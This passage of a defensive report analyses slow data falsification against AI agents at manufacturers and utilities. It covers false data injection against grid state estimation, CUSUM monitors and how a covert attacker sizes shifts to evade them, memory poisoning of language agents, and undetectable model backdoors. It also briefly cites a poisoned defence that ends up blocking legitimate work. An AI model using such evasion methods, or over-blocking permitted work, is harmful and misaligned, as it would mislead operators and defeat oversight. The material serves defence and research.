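If there is one false rejection every two months and each costs $10,000 a month, doubling the time to discovery quadruples the loss, from $90,000 after six months to $360,000 after twelve.

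T is the hardest value to estimate. The BRICKSTORM average of 393 days, about 13 months, is a reasonable starting point, but it measures how long intruders went undetected. A false test result can remain in the files after the intruder has gone, so the manufacturer should repeat the calculation with a longer period, such as three years.

For a leak, the lead that the manufacturer loses is a better measure than these formulas, because the Drift attackers needed only about ten days and nobody can retrieve a copied file. If a rival would have needed 18 months to catch up and the stolen files cut that to six, the loss is the extra profit the manufacturer would have made in the other 12 months.

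These estimates don't give the probability of an attack, but the manufacturer can work out how likely an attack would have to be for a protection to pay for itself. If a protection costs $50,000 a year and would prevent the whole $3.6 million loss from the false test result, it is worth buying if the chance of such an attack exceeds about 1.4 per cent a year. If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to about 2.8 per cent.

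## Estimating the damage to power, water and other infrastructure

False data wastes a manufacturer's time and money. At a utility, it can also wear out machines or interrupt the supply. The damage depends on how far a wrong decision gets before a person or a safety device stops it. An agent might only advise an engineer, who makes the decision. It might schedule work within limits, as the utility agent does with maintenance, or it might change equipment settings directly without waiting for anyone.

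### What AI does at utilities in 2026

The best-documented use of agents is advisory. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers agents for interconnection studies, which predict how a new power station or large customer would affect the grid. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses them to prepare data and run analyses. Ordinary simulation software still calculates the physics, and Duke's engineers make all final decisions. According to AWS, data preparation now takes hours instead of about two weeks.

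An engineer who receives finished files saves the two weeks it can take to assemble line ratings, but has less chance to notice a rating that looks wrong. If a rating is false, even a sound simulation will give a wrong answer, so an attacker doesn't have to tamper with the program as fast16's makers did.

Other advisory tools are still at the research stage. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a US national laboratory's tests of tools that could help operators plan power shut-offs during wildfires. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that US government awards announced in July 2026 include one for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", intended for local distribution networks.

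*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities also use AI to forecast demand and decide which maintenance to do first. Ranking jobs is close to scheduling them, because a job at the bottom of the list may not get done this year.

Some AI systems also control equipment directly, mostly outside the control room. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings and others that move electricity use to cheaper hours. These are AI in a broad sense and need not contain a language model. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, the heating and cooling systems more than doubled the grid's energy reserves. A grid that came to rely on those reserves could lose them if false data made many buildings draw power at the wrong time.

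Little is public about how utilities use AI, and regulators have begun to say so. In September 2026 New York ordered its utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses. In October Connecticut's attorney general said that utilities in his state use AI but that the extent is not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). He requested a review of AI use that would cover electric, gas and water systems (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026). More agents may therefore have direct control of infrastructure than the published cases suggest.

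Utilities themselves may not know much more. An expert told Wilden that most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

### The December 2025 guidance

The main official advice on using AI in systems that control physical equipment is CISA's voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ (2025), the New Zealand partner, gives the same date and mentions no revision, but a utility should check for a newer edition before relying on the details.

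The guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider whether a particular use suits the plant, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. Several of its recommendations bear directly on how much damage a misled agent can do:

- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.
- Operators should limit active control by AI unless a person is involved.
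- Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation.
- Data should flow out of the plant's network to the AI system, without giving that system a permanent way in.

CISA and its partners note that predictive models typically work close to the equipment, while language models typically work on the business network, sometimes with data exported from the plant. The example utility agent fits this arrangement. One-way export protects the pumps from the agent, but an intruder on the business network can still feed the agent false data by altering the exported sensor history, without reaching the plant. The original history inside the plant can then serve as an independent reference if someone compares the two.

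The agencies warn of data poisoning and manipulated data, but they use "model drift" to mean that a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. Slow drift, as this report uses the term, can mislead a model that still works as well as it did when it was deployed.

### What still limits a misled agent

Some of the limits on damage are physical. A dosing pump can deliver only so much chemical per hour, a full reservoir takes time to drain, and a bearing wears over weeks or months. An operator therefore often has time to notice a bad decision before it causes the most damage.

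Safety devices also limit the damage. A protective relay disconnects a line or transformer when it measures a dangerous current, and a relief valve opens when pressure gets too high. These devices usually act on their own measurements or on simple mechanics, so a false note in the agent's memory does not affect them. Customers can still lose power or water when these devices act, for example when a relay protects a transformer by switching it off.

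People can also limit the damage. If altered water analyses lead the utility agent to propose too little disinfectant, an operator still has to enter the dose, but this adds little protection if the operator relies on the same analyses. A fresh sample tested at an outside laboratory would contradict the altered records. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it.

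These limits work best against sudden, extreme errors. A relay won't trip because a service is four months late. The safety devices also need testing, and the utility agent keeps the maintenance calendar. If an intruder changes the recorded date of a relief valve's last test, the agent may postpone the next one, and nobody will find out that the valve sticks until the pressure rises.

A utility's own limits may not protect its neighbours either. RAND researchers ran thousands of power grid simulations and found that overall performance began to slip as more operators used AI, because operators without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. The simulations included no falsified data, but a misled agent could confuse neighbouring operators in a similar way.

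### Why readings that agree can all be wrong

Power companies have long had to deal with faulty meters, usually by comparing meters with one another. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker can defeat this comparison.

A control centre cannot measure everything, so it calculates the condition of the grid from the readings it has. Engineers call this state estimation. In the simplified model that Liu and colleagues use,

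z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of meter readings, x the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid, and e the list of meter errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on those quantities, which follows from the layout of the lines and their electrical properties. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residuals, z − Hx̂, which are the gaps between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the residuals are large, at least one meter is probably wrong.

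Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of errors c, the new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate has moved by c, but the residuals have not changed, so readings that passed the check before the attack will still pass it.

For example, if three meters measure the same flow, the matrix H is a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings.

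| Case | Meter A | Meter B | Meter C | Estimate | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 10.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.02 |
| Attacker adds 2 to all three | 12.1 | 11.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.02 |
| Attacker adds 2 to A and B only | 12.1 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 2.69 |
| Operator then discards C | 12.1 | 11.9 | – | 12.0 | 0.02 |

If each meter has a typical error of 0.1, a check with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would raise the alarm when the sum reaches about 0.06. The attack on all three meters passes easily. If the attacker cannot reach meter C, the sum rises to about 2.7, roughly 45 times the alarm level.

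But an alarm does not show which meter is false. One standard method removes the reading with the largest residual and repeats the calculation. Here that reading comes from C, the only meter the attacker has not manipulated, and removing it produces the estimate of 12 that the attacker wanted. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a research survey, lists a "data framing" attack that exploits this kind of removal. An operator therefore has to decide in advance which meter to trust more, and why.

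Meter C also limits how far an attacker can move the estimate without setting off the alarm. If the attacker raises A and B by equal amounts d, the sum is 0.02 + ⅔d², which reaches the alarm level of 0.06 when d is about 0.24. The estimate has then moved by only 0.16. Spreading the change over a year does not raise this limit, because each reading has to agree with C, not just with last week's reading. Without C, the comparison would not limit how far the attacker could move the estimate.

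Agreement between records is evidence that they are accurate only if the attacker could not have changed them all. An agent that compares a sensor history, a maintenance record and an operator's log learns little if one stolen account can edit all three. One figure that a technician reads from a gauge on the pump would be better evidence than ten more records in the same database.

### What an attacker has to know and control

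A false list of readings must fit H to pass the check. Liu and colleagues state that utilities usually keep the information in H secret and that altering meter readings is not easy. They also note that maps, satellite photographs and deceived employees can reveal much about a grid.

The number of meters an attacker needs depends on which ones they can reach. With m meters and n unknown quantities, controlling any m − n + 1 meters is always enough. That means all three meters in the toy case, and 824 in the largest grid the researchers tested, a standard research model with 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns.

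An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise needs far fewer than one who compromises them at random. Liu and colleagues found that four were enough in each of their five test grids if the attacker did not care which error resulted, because each point in a grid connects to only a few others. Changing the estimate of one particular quantity took at most ten meters in most cases. With 30 per cent of the meters picked at random, an undetected attack was possible about 60 per cent of the time in the largest grid and about 10 per cent of the time in a smaller one.

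An attacker may not need to know H beforehand. Higgins, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information*, reported that an attacker could learn a grid's layout and electrical properties from measurements of power flows. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) described limits to such methods. Some work only if customers' demand varies independently, which is unlikely on a cold evening when many customers turn on their heating at once. Others assume that the meters have only simple random errors.

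*From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) finds that an attacker must know the closed loops in a grid, and the relative electrical properties of the lines in them, to have every undetectable attack available. The loops matter because the comparison of readings relies on a physical rule that the flows around each loop have to satisfy. In the simplified model, past measurements can supply a usable approximation of the loops and line properties. In the more realistic model of alternating current, the researchers consider it almost impossible to work out the right loops from measurements alone, though someone who already has a map of the grid can do much better.

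Their result seems to conflict with that of Higgins and colleagues, who also used an alternating-current model. Li and colleagues suggest one reason. They describe what appears to be the same method as needing voltages as well as power flows. Both teams agree that stored measurements help an attacker, which matters more to a defender than their disagreement. A state that copies a utility's network diagrams and a year of readings has what it needs to make false readings consistent. CISA and its partners likewise list network diagrams and other engineering documents among the data to protect first.

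In the simplified model, the flow reading on a line that belongs to no loop can't be checked against other flow readings. A utility with a single line to a remote town therefore benefits more from a second, separately secured meter there than from another meter in a well-connected part of the grid.

Securing meters is not enough, because the control centre must also know which lines are connected, and an attacker may falsify that information instead. The 2021 survey describes attacks that make the readings fit a false layout of the grid, and *One Breaker is Enough* (2015) belongs to the same line of research. An accurate meter can then look faulty because the control centre compares its readings with the false layout.

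The readings in the utility agent's maintenance records are related, even though the agent has no matrix H for them. A worn pump vibrates more, runs hotter and may use more power for the same flow. An intruder who lowers only the vibration readings leaves the same kind of mismatch as fast16 did. To avoid that mismatch, the intruder has to change every value that the agent or an engineer might compare.

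### Scenario: a year of false maintenance records

The following scenario and its figures are invented. An intruder with a stolen account can edit a water and power company's exported sensor history and maintenance database, but cannot reach the plant's controllers. For a year, the intruder changes the records that the company's AI agent uses to plan maintenance.

One pump runs every day. Its vibration is 6 millimetres per second in January and rises by 0.04 each week, so it should reach the service limit of 7 in week 25. The intruder lowers the stored readings by a further 0.2 per cent each week. After t weeks the agent reads

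(6 + 0.04t) × 0.998ᵗ,

which does not reach 7 until week 40. By then the true value is 7.6, and the pump has run for 15 weeks longer than it should have. Suppose that such a delay turns an $8,000 service into a $60,000 repair one time in four. The average extra cost is then a quarter of $52,000, or $13,000. A utility could absorb that without asking many questions, since bearings also wear early because of poor lubrication or bad alignment.

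The intruder can also worsen a healthy transformer's stored test results, which leads the agent to bring forward an expensive overhaul. Because the maintenance budget is fixed, equipment that needs work has to wait. Falsifying the records of even one machine therefore tends to both waste money and add wear to other equipment.

CISA and its partners give a hypothetical example of AI that predicts generator failures. The only risk they mention in it is that the company replaces equipment too early. A patient attacker may prefer that the company replaces it too late. In the example, success means cutting downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. An agent that wrongly postpones servicing could appear to meet both targets in its first year, because machines stay in use and the company pays for less work.

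The most serious harm may come from equipment that rarely runs. The company has a pumping station with four pumps, of which any two can meet ordinary demand. All four have to run during a major fire or flood. Each pump normally has a 98 per cent chance of working when needed. The intruder enters services and tests that never took place for two of them, and after a year of neglect their chance has fallen to 80 per cent. If the pumps fail independently, the station's chances are:

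| Situation | Pumps needed | With honest records | With two neglected pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand | Any two | More than 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Emergency | All four | 92% | 61% |

On an ordinary day the company would hardly notice the difference. In an emergency, the chance that the station cannot pump enough rises from about 8 per cent to about 39 per cent. A test with all four pumps at full load would reveal the weakness, but the false records list such a test as already done.

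If such an emergency has a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year and a shortfall costs $10 million, the neglect adds an expected loss of

0.05 × (0.92 − 0.61) × $10 million ≈ $155,000 a year.

This is a reasonable estimate for an accident but may be far too low for an attack. It assumes that emergencies happen at random, but a state may be able to cause one or act during a crisis it helped create. If the state can choose the day, the 5 per cent no longer applies, and the expected loss on that day is about $3.1 million.

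This kind of manipulation would suit a group such as Volt Typhoon, which seemed to be preparing for a crisis, better than causing slight bearing wear over a year. But it is unreliable, because the neglected pumps would still work more often than not, and an engineer might run them before the crisis and find the fault. A state might therefore weaken reserve equipment only to slow repairs after a direct attack.

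## Knowing what monitoring can and cannot detect

An intruder who lowers a pump's stored vibration readings by a further 0.2 per cent each week can pass any check that looks at one week at a time. A monitor can find the change if it adds up small deviations over many weeks. How long this takes depends on how large the change is compared with ordinary variation, and on how many false alarms the utility is willing to investigate.

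### Adding up small deviations

The usual method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), contrasts it with the older Shewhart chart, which compares each new reading with a limit and ignores the earlier ones.

Let xₙ be the distance of reading n from its normal value, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much honest readings vary). If the monitor is looking for a shift of size δ, its total after each reading is

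Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + δxₙ − δ²/2),

and it raises an alarm when W reaches a limit h. While the readings are honest, subtracting δ²/2 pulls the total back towards zero. After a shift of δ, the total grows by δ²/2 per reading on average. With δ = 1, for example, readings of 0.3, −0.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4 give totals of 0, 0, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0. None of the five readings is unusual, but three high ones in a row have started to count. To look for lowered readings, the utility reverses the sign of x.

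A lower limit finds a shift sooner but causes more false alarms. If γ is the average time between false alarms, a common approximation for the average delay is

delay ≈ ln(γ) / (δ²/2).

With one reading a day and γ = 1,000 days, the approximation gives a detection delay of about 14 days for a shift of 1 standard deviation and about 1,380 days for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. If daily damage is proportional to the shift, the smaller shift does about ten times as much damage before the alarm (0.1 × 1,380 = 138, against 14).

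The second delay cannot be right for this monitor, because chance alone would set it off after 1,000 days on average. The approximation holds only when false alarms are very rare compared with the time needed to find the shift. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an attacker who knows γ and chooses a shift small enough to make the approximation fail. For normally distributed readings, their analysis leads to two equations:

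γ = (eʰ − h − 1) / (δ²/2)

delay = (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / (δ²/2)

The utility solves the first for the limit h and puts the result into the second. For γ = 1,000 days, this gives:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay by the simple approximation | Delay by the two equations | Damage before the alarm (shift × delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 days | 10 days | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 days | 31 days | 16 |
| 0.2 | 345 days | 111 days | 22 |
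| 0.1 | 1,380 days | 243 days | 24 |
| 0.05 | 5,530 days | 431 days | 22 |
| 0.02 | 34,500 days | 682 days | 14 |

The smaller shift therefore does a little over twice the damage of the larger one if the utility sets a separate limit for each. If it sets both limits at ln(γ), or 6.9, the difference is tenfold again. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives this limit as one that keeps false alarms at least γ days apart on average. For a shift of 0.1, it keeps them about 198,000 days apart, or more than 500 years, and the monitor takes over three years to detect the shift. A utility that uses this limit may get a far less sensitive monitor than it wanted.

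Damage in the table is greatest for a shift of about 0.1. Smaller shifts go undetected for longer, but they do so much less harm each day that the total is lower. The maximum damage grows with the square root of γ. If the utility accepts a false alarm only once in 4,000 days, an attacker who knows this can do about twice as much damage, on average, before an alarm.

An alarm about a very small shift is also weak evidence. If a monitor takes 243 days to find a real shift and goes off by chance every 1,000 days, an alarm gives an engineer little reason to suspect an intruder. Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a simulated shift of 0.1, which was too small to see in a graph of the readings. With a limit of 2, the alarm came 60 readings after the shift began, while a limit of 1 caused a false alarm before it began. Detection after 60 readings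 was lucky, since the equations above give an average of about 227 for a limit of 2.

### When the assumptions fail

These delays apply when the readings are independent and normally distributed, the monitor is set to their true normal level, and the utility has tuned it to the right shift. Real sensor readings are often not independent. Xie and colleagues give the example of sensors that watch a river for contamination, whose readings tend to be correlated across time and location. A pump that works harder during a hot week will produce several high readings in a row for one innocent reason, and a monitor that treats them as independent evidence will raise too many alarms.

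The utility also does not know how large a shift an intruder will choose. A monitor tuned to a shift of 1 needs about 440 days to detect a shift of 0.1, compared with 243 for a monitor tuned to 0.1. The monitor tuned to 0.1 detects a shift of 1 after about 21 days, compared with 10 for the monitor tuned to 1. Running both takes little computing power, but together they may cause up to twice as many false alarms as one alone.

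The smallest shifts often matter less than the table implies. If the pump's readings have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is only 0.2 per cent of the reading, which will hardly ever change a service date. An intruder who wants the readings to be 10 per cent too low must move them by 5 standard deviations, and a monitor with a sound baseline will detect that long before the year ends. Suppose the pump's true vibration is steady and the monitor is tuned to a shift of 1 standard deviation, with its limit set to give one false alarm in 1,000 readings. Ignoring chance variation, the total starts to grow after week 5 and passes the limit in week 16, when the stored reading is about 3 per cent too low.

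Slow drift is therefore much easier to find in precise measurements than in noisy ones. If untampered readings had a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the same 10 per cent error would be only half a standard deviation.

A pump that is wearing out is harder to monitor. Its true vibration rises every week, and the intruder makes the stored readings rise more slowly. A monitor that checks for a steady value will report an increase, which an engineer would attribute to ordinary wear. To detect the manipulation, the utility has to compare the increase with an expected rate, perhaps estimated from similar pumps whose records the intruder cannot reach. Consistent falsification can defeat even that comparison. In the three-meter example, the attacker who changed every meter created no extra disagreement among them for the monitor to add up, however long it ran.

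### Contaminated baselines

A monitor compares new data with a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour. If an intruder has already altered that record, the monitor treats the false values as normal. The intruders who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor went undetected for more than a year on average, so a utility that starts monitoring today cannot assume that last year's sensor history is accurate. If the intruder later leaves and the readings return to their true level, the monitor may raise its first alarm in response to accurate readings.

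A baseline that keeps updating can also shift along with manipulated data. Suppose the utility compares each week's reading with the average of the previous four weeks. That average lags the current reading by two and a half weeks, so a drift of 0.2 per cent a week produces a gap of only 0.5 per cent. The gap stays the same whether the stored reading is 2 per cent or 20 per cent below the true value.

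Freezing the baseline avoids this problem, but repairs, seasons and new equipment change what is normal, and a monitor with an old baseline will eventually raise alarms about all of them. The utility then has to update the baseline, and a careless update can include whatever an intruder has changed since the last one.

Monitors that learn from attacks can go wrong even when nobody edits their records. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes its own security rules. After a real harmful episode, the defence stores a rule against it. The rule blocks the original attack, but it also causes a lasting failure in which the system stops doing work it should do. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the utility agent could therefore try to make its defences block legitimate maintenance.

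### Why most alarms may be false

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose the research agent's memory holds a million entries and an attacker has planted 1 in 10,000 of them. A detector with 99 per cent sensitivity flags 99 of the 100 planted entries. If it also flags 1 per cent of honest entries, it raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

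99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent.

The detector may still be useful, depending on how long each alarm takes to check. If an engineer needs 15 minutes for each, finding one planted entry takes about 25 hours of work, which is a small loss compared with rejecting a good alloy for two years. An agent that stores 200 entries a day would produce about two alarms daily, which one person could handle. It is harder to keep that person attentive after a hundred false alarms, especially when the planted entry is a plausible fact that no one can disprove without an independent reference.

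Reducing false alarms helps more than raising sensitivity. If the detector flagged only 1 honest entry in 10,000, half of its alarms would be correct. The utility or manufacturer could get the same result by adding a second detector with the original error rates and checking only the entries that both flagged, provided the detectors' errors were independent. Two detectors that use the same altered test file will make the same mistake, much as fast16 could return the same wrong result on a second computer.

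A stricter threshold for raising alarms also misses more attacks. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) used clinical records and three language models to test filters that score how far an agent should trust each memory. With a badly chosen threshold, a filter either rejected every entry or let subtle attacks through. Defenders have trouble choosing a good threshold because nobody knows what share of entries are planted. In most organisations the share is probably zero, so every alarm would be false.

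### What language agents add

Unlike a pump's vibration, which has a true value, a ranking of alloys depends on judgement. Two careful engineers could rank the same ten alloys differently, so a monitor cannot simply compare the research agent's ranking with a correct one. It can check the test results behind the ranking, or look for a change in how often the agent favours a certain kind of alloy. New test data or a new model version may also cause such a change, and the monitor needs a new baseline after the model changes.

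Language models can also answer the same request differently each time. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent recommends an alloy in 70 per cent of runs when its notes are accurate and in 60 per cent when one note is false. An engineer would need about 350 runs with the false note and 350 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A handful of tests would not reveal a difference of this size, but it could matter over a year of decisions.

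The engineer may not know which note to remove. Pan and colleagues point out that testing the effect of each retrieved memory separately requires replaying the whole task once for each memory. With five notes, there would be six versions to test, one with all the notes and five with a different note removed. At 350 runs per version, the full test would take 2,100 runs. A company might do this for a decision about a major alloy, but not for every maintenance order.

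Manipulation is also hard to detect because an agent may make a bad recommendation months after reading the document that caused it. The split claims that Gao and colleagues tested look harmless when the software writes them to memory, and Dash and colleagues found that existing filters for prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning.

Researchers linked to the University of Calgary examined this delay in 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the journal as *IEEE Access*. Stuff republished an account by one of the researchers, who worked with Hadis Karimipour of the university. They studied four types of attack:

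- chain poisoning
- policy rewriting
- backdoor triggering
- slow drift

In each simulation, the researchers followed the agent through several interactions to see how its behaviour developed and whether the attack succeeded. Some attacks were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour for much of the sequence. Slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. The researchers' account gives no detection rates for the four types of attack, so it does not show how often this happened.

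Some attacks looked more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next before they took full effect. This is a problem for cumulative monitoring as well as for single checks, because a running total falls whenever the agent appears normal.

The researchers conclude that testers should follow an agent through a whole sequence of interactions. Their simulations support this, but the researchers constructed the attacks themselves, so the results do not measure how common such attacks are outside the laboratory. The simulated drift also took place over several interactions, which is much shorter than a manipulation that lasts a year. The account does not report how often a monitor that follows whole sequences would wrongly flag an honest agent. Because of the base-rate problem, that figure is as important as the number of attacks the monitor catches.

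Some attacks leave a recognisable pattern. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied attacks that make an agent send email to an address stored in its memory. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to look up the address before sending the email, and ordinary sessions rarely contained that sequence. Because the attack depends on the sequence, an attacker cannot easily avoid it in that kind of system. The sequence would not appear in an agent that loads all its notes at the start of a session. Checking for this kind of pattern would also miss a false service interval, because the utility agent normally looks up an interval and then schedules a service.

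A monitor can also examine what a memory search returns before the model answers. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports that such a monitor recognised a large share of the risky cases. It also finds that the safety of an agent's memory changes over time, so one day's test cannot establish that the memory will stay safe. For the utility, checking at retrieval is more practical than checking the whole memory, because it covers only the notes about to influence a decision.

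### Why undetectable backdoors are a narrower problem

A backdoor in a model is a hidden mechanism that changes the model's output when an attacker supplies a specially prepared input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a strict mathematical sense. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor that gets any application approved after a tiny change, such as altering a few digits in the requested amount, and the bank's tests find nothing wrong.

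The first theorem covers a bank that can query the model but cannot inspect its internal workings. It assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, for every training procedure, a dishonest trainer can produce a model with a backdoor that no efficient test can detect through queries alone.

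The method relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature check that runs beside the original model. If part of the input is a valid signature, the check overrides the model's answer. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ would take an infeasible amount of computing. Seeing examples of the attack does not help anyone create new ones.

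The second theorem is stronger but applies only to a particular method of training simple networks, called random Fourier features. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, even a bank that has the complete model and its training data cannot detect the backdoor. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. A similar theorem covers another simple kind of network under a different assumption.

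Both theorems concern an attacker who controls the training of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A state that edits the manufacturer's test files or the utility's sensor history does not control the training, and its false records can conflict with evidence outside the computer. For example, an engineer could repeat a fatigue test and find that an alloy survives longer than the file indicates.

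The definition of undetectability also rules out much of what a slow manipulator wants. To be undetectable, a backdoored model has to give the same answers as an honestly trained one on practically all ordinary inputs. If it rated one type of alloy a little too low in everyday work, enough tests against reliable data could reveal the difference. An undetectable backdoor suits an attacker who wants to control a few chosen decisions and can get a prepared input to the model each time.

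A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe averaging a model's answers over several slightly altered versions of an input, which can cancel the effect of a small hidden change. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large that change can be, and too much averaging makes the model less accurate. The defender could also verify the training, including the random numbers used in it. Further training is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build a network that ordinary training steps leave unchanged.

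An attacker who can only poison training data has less control than one who trains the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker cannot get this kind of cryptographic protection if the secret rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Poisoning can install only a rule that the model can learn from examples, and a defender with as many suitable examples can run the same training to learn that rule too.

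Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn and there were 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models applied the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule was hard to learn, neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing.

The result covers working out a backdoor's rule once a defender has examples of what sets it off, but finding those examples may be the hardest part. When Kaneko used an existing search method to find them in the model itself, the defender did well with simple triggers but usually failed within the test's limits when a trigger had ten parts. The defender also needs the model's weights, which a manufacturer that rents its model through an online service does not have. That manufacturer depends on the developer to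 make this check.

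## Choosing and testing protections

A slow manipulation may go unnoticed for months, so a defender should first limit the harm false data can cause and then add ways to detect it. Limits on an agent's powers work even if nobody recognises a false record, whereas comparisons, repeated tests and approvals take people's time every month. Some protections also depend on others. For example, software cannot restrict what a web page may authorise unless it has recorded which notes came from that page.

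### Limit what the agent may change

The utility should cap the total time by which its agent can postpone a maintenance service. If the only cap is two weeks per month, the agent can still postpone a service by 24 weeks in a year. In the earlier example, false readings led the agent to move a pump's service from week 25 to week 40. If staff had serviced the pump by week 30 whatever its readings, the delay would have been 5 weeks instead of 15. The software that enforces the cap must take the date of the last service from a record that the intruder cannot edit, such as the accounts department's copy of the contractor's invoice.

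The manufacturer can give every new document the strictest confidentiality label and let only a person relax it. It can also set a deadline for testing each alloy, because an alloy that stays at the end of the queue is effectively rejected.

These caps work whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or only misled it. They do not prevent errors within the permitted range, and they cost money, because the utility will service some pumps that could have run longer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends supplementing least-privilege access, which gives an agent only the access its work requires, with controls on data flow.

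### Restrict what enters memory

An attacker can change an agent's memory by editing it directly or by getting the agent to save something false. Ordinary access control deals with direct edits. The account that can edit the memory should not be able to edit test files or sensor histories, so that one stolen password does not give access to both the memory and those records.

Dash and colleagues recommend precise rules for what an agent saves, rather than a general instruction to keep useful information. The utility agent could save the fix for a fault once an engineer has confirmed it, but look up service intervals in the current manual each time. The research agent could save a reference to a paper without saving the paper's conclusion as a fact. Both agents would then work more slowly and forget some useful information.

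Software can also check each entry before saving it. MemPoison, a July 2026 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, compared several such checks. A direct attack puts the whole false claim in one entry, and a split attack spreads it over several. A dormant attack has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as a month-end report. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent gave the attacker's answer, and the percentage of correct answers when there was no attack.

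| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| A model judges each entry before saving | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
| Retrieval favours reliable sources | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Several methods combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

The consistency check prevented about 89 per cent of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 56 per cent of the split ones and 64 per cent of the dormant ones. Dormant entries and the parts of a split claim look harmless when the agent saves them. A check that compares new entries with old ones also favours whatever was saved first, so if a false service interval is already in memory, the correction will look inconsistent.

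Gradual changes can also get past such a check. If the check accepts any value within 5 per cent of the last one, ten accepted changes can lower a figure to about 60 per cent of its original value (0.95¹⁰). The utility can prevent this by comparing each new value with one that an engineer approved at the start, but engineers will then have to review more legitimate changes.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested AM-Sentry, a defence with three levels of strictness for saving entries and an optional second screen at retrieval. At the strictest level, a model scores each entry on seven points, including its source and potential for harm. A second model then looks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first. This level let through an average of 15 per cent of the attack entries with three of the four models tested, but 77 per cent with the small model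 Llama 3.1 8B. With the retrieval screen added, complete attacks succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time on average, or 20 per cent with Llama.

The defence made the agents only slightly less useful. With the memory system A-Mem, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched a reference fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models. The agents chose the right tool about as often as before. But the test covered a single simulated working week, and the attackers did not know about the defence.

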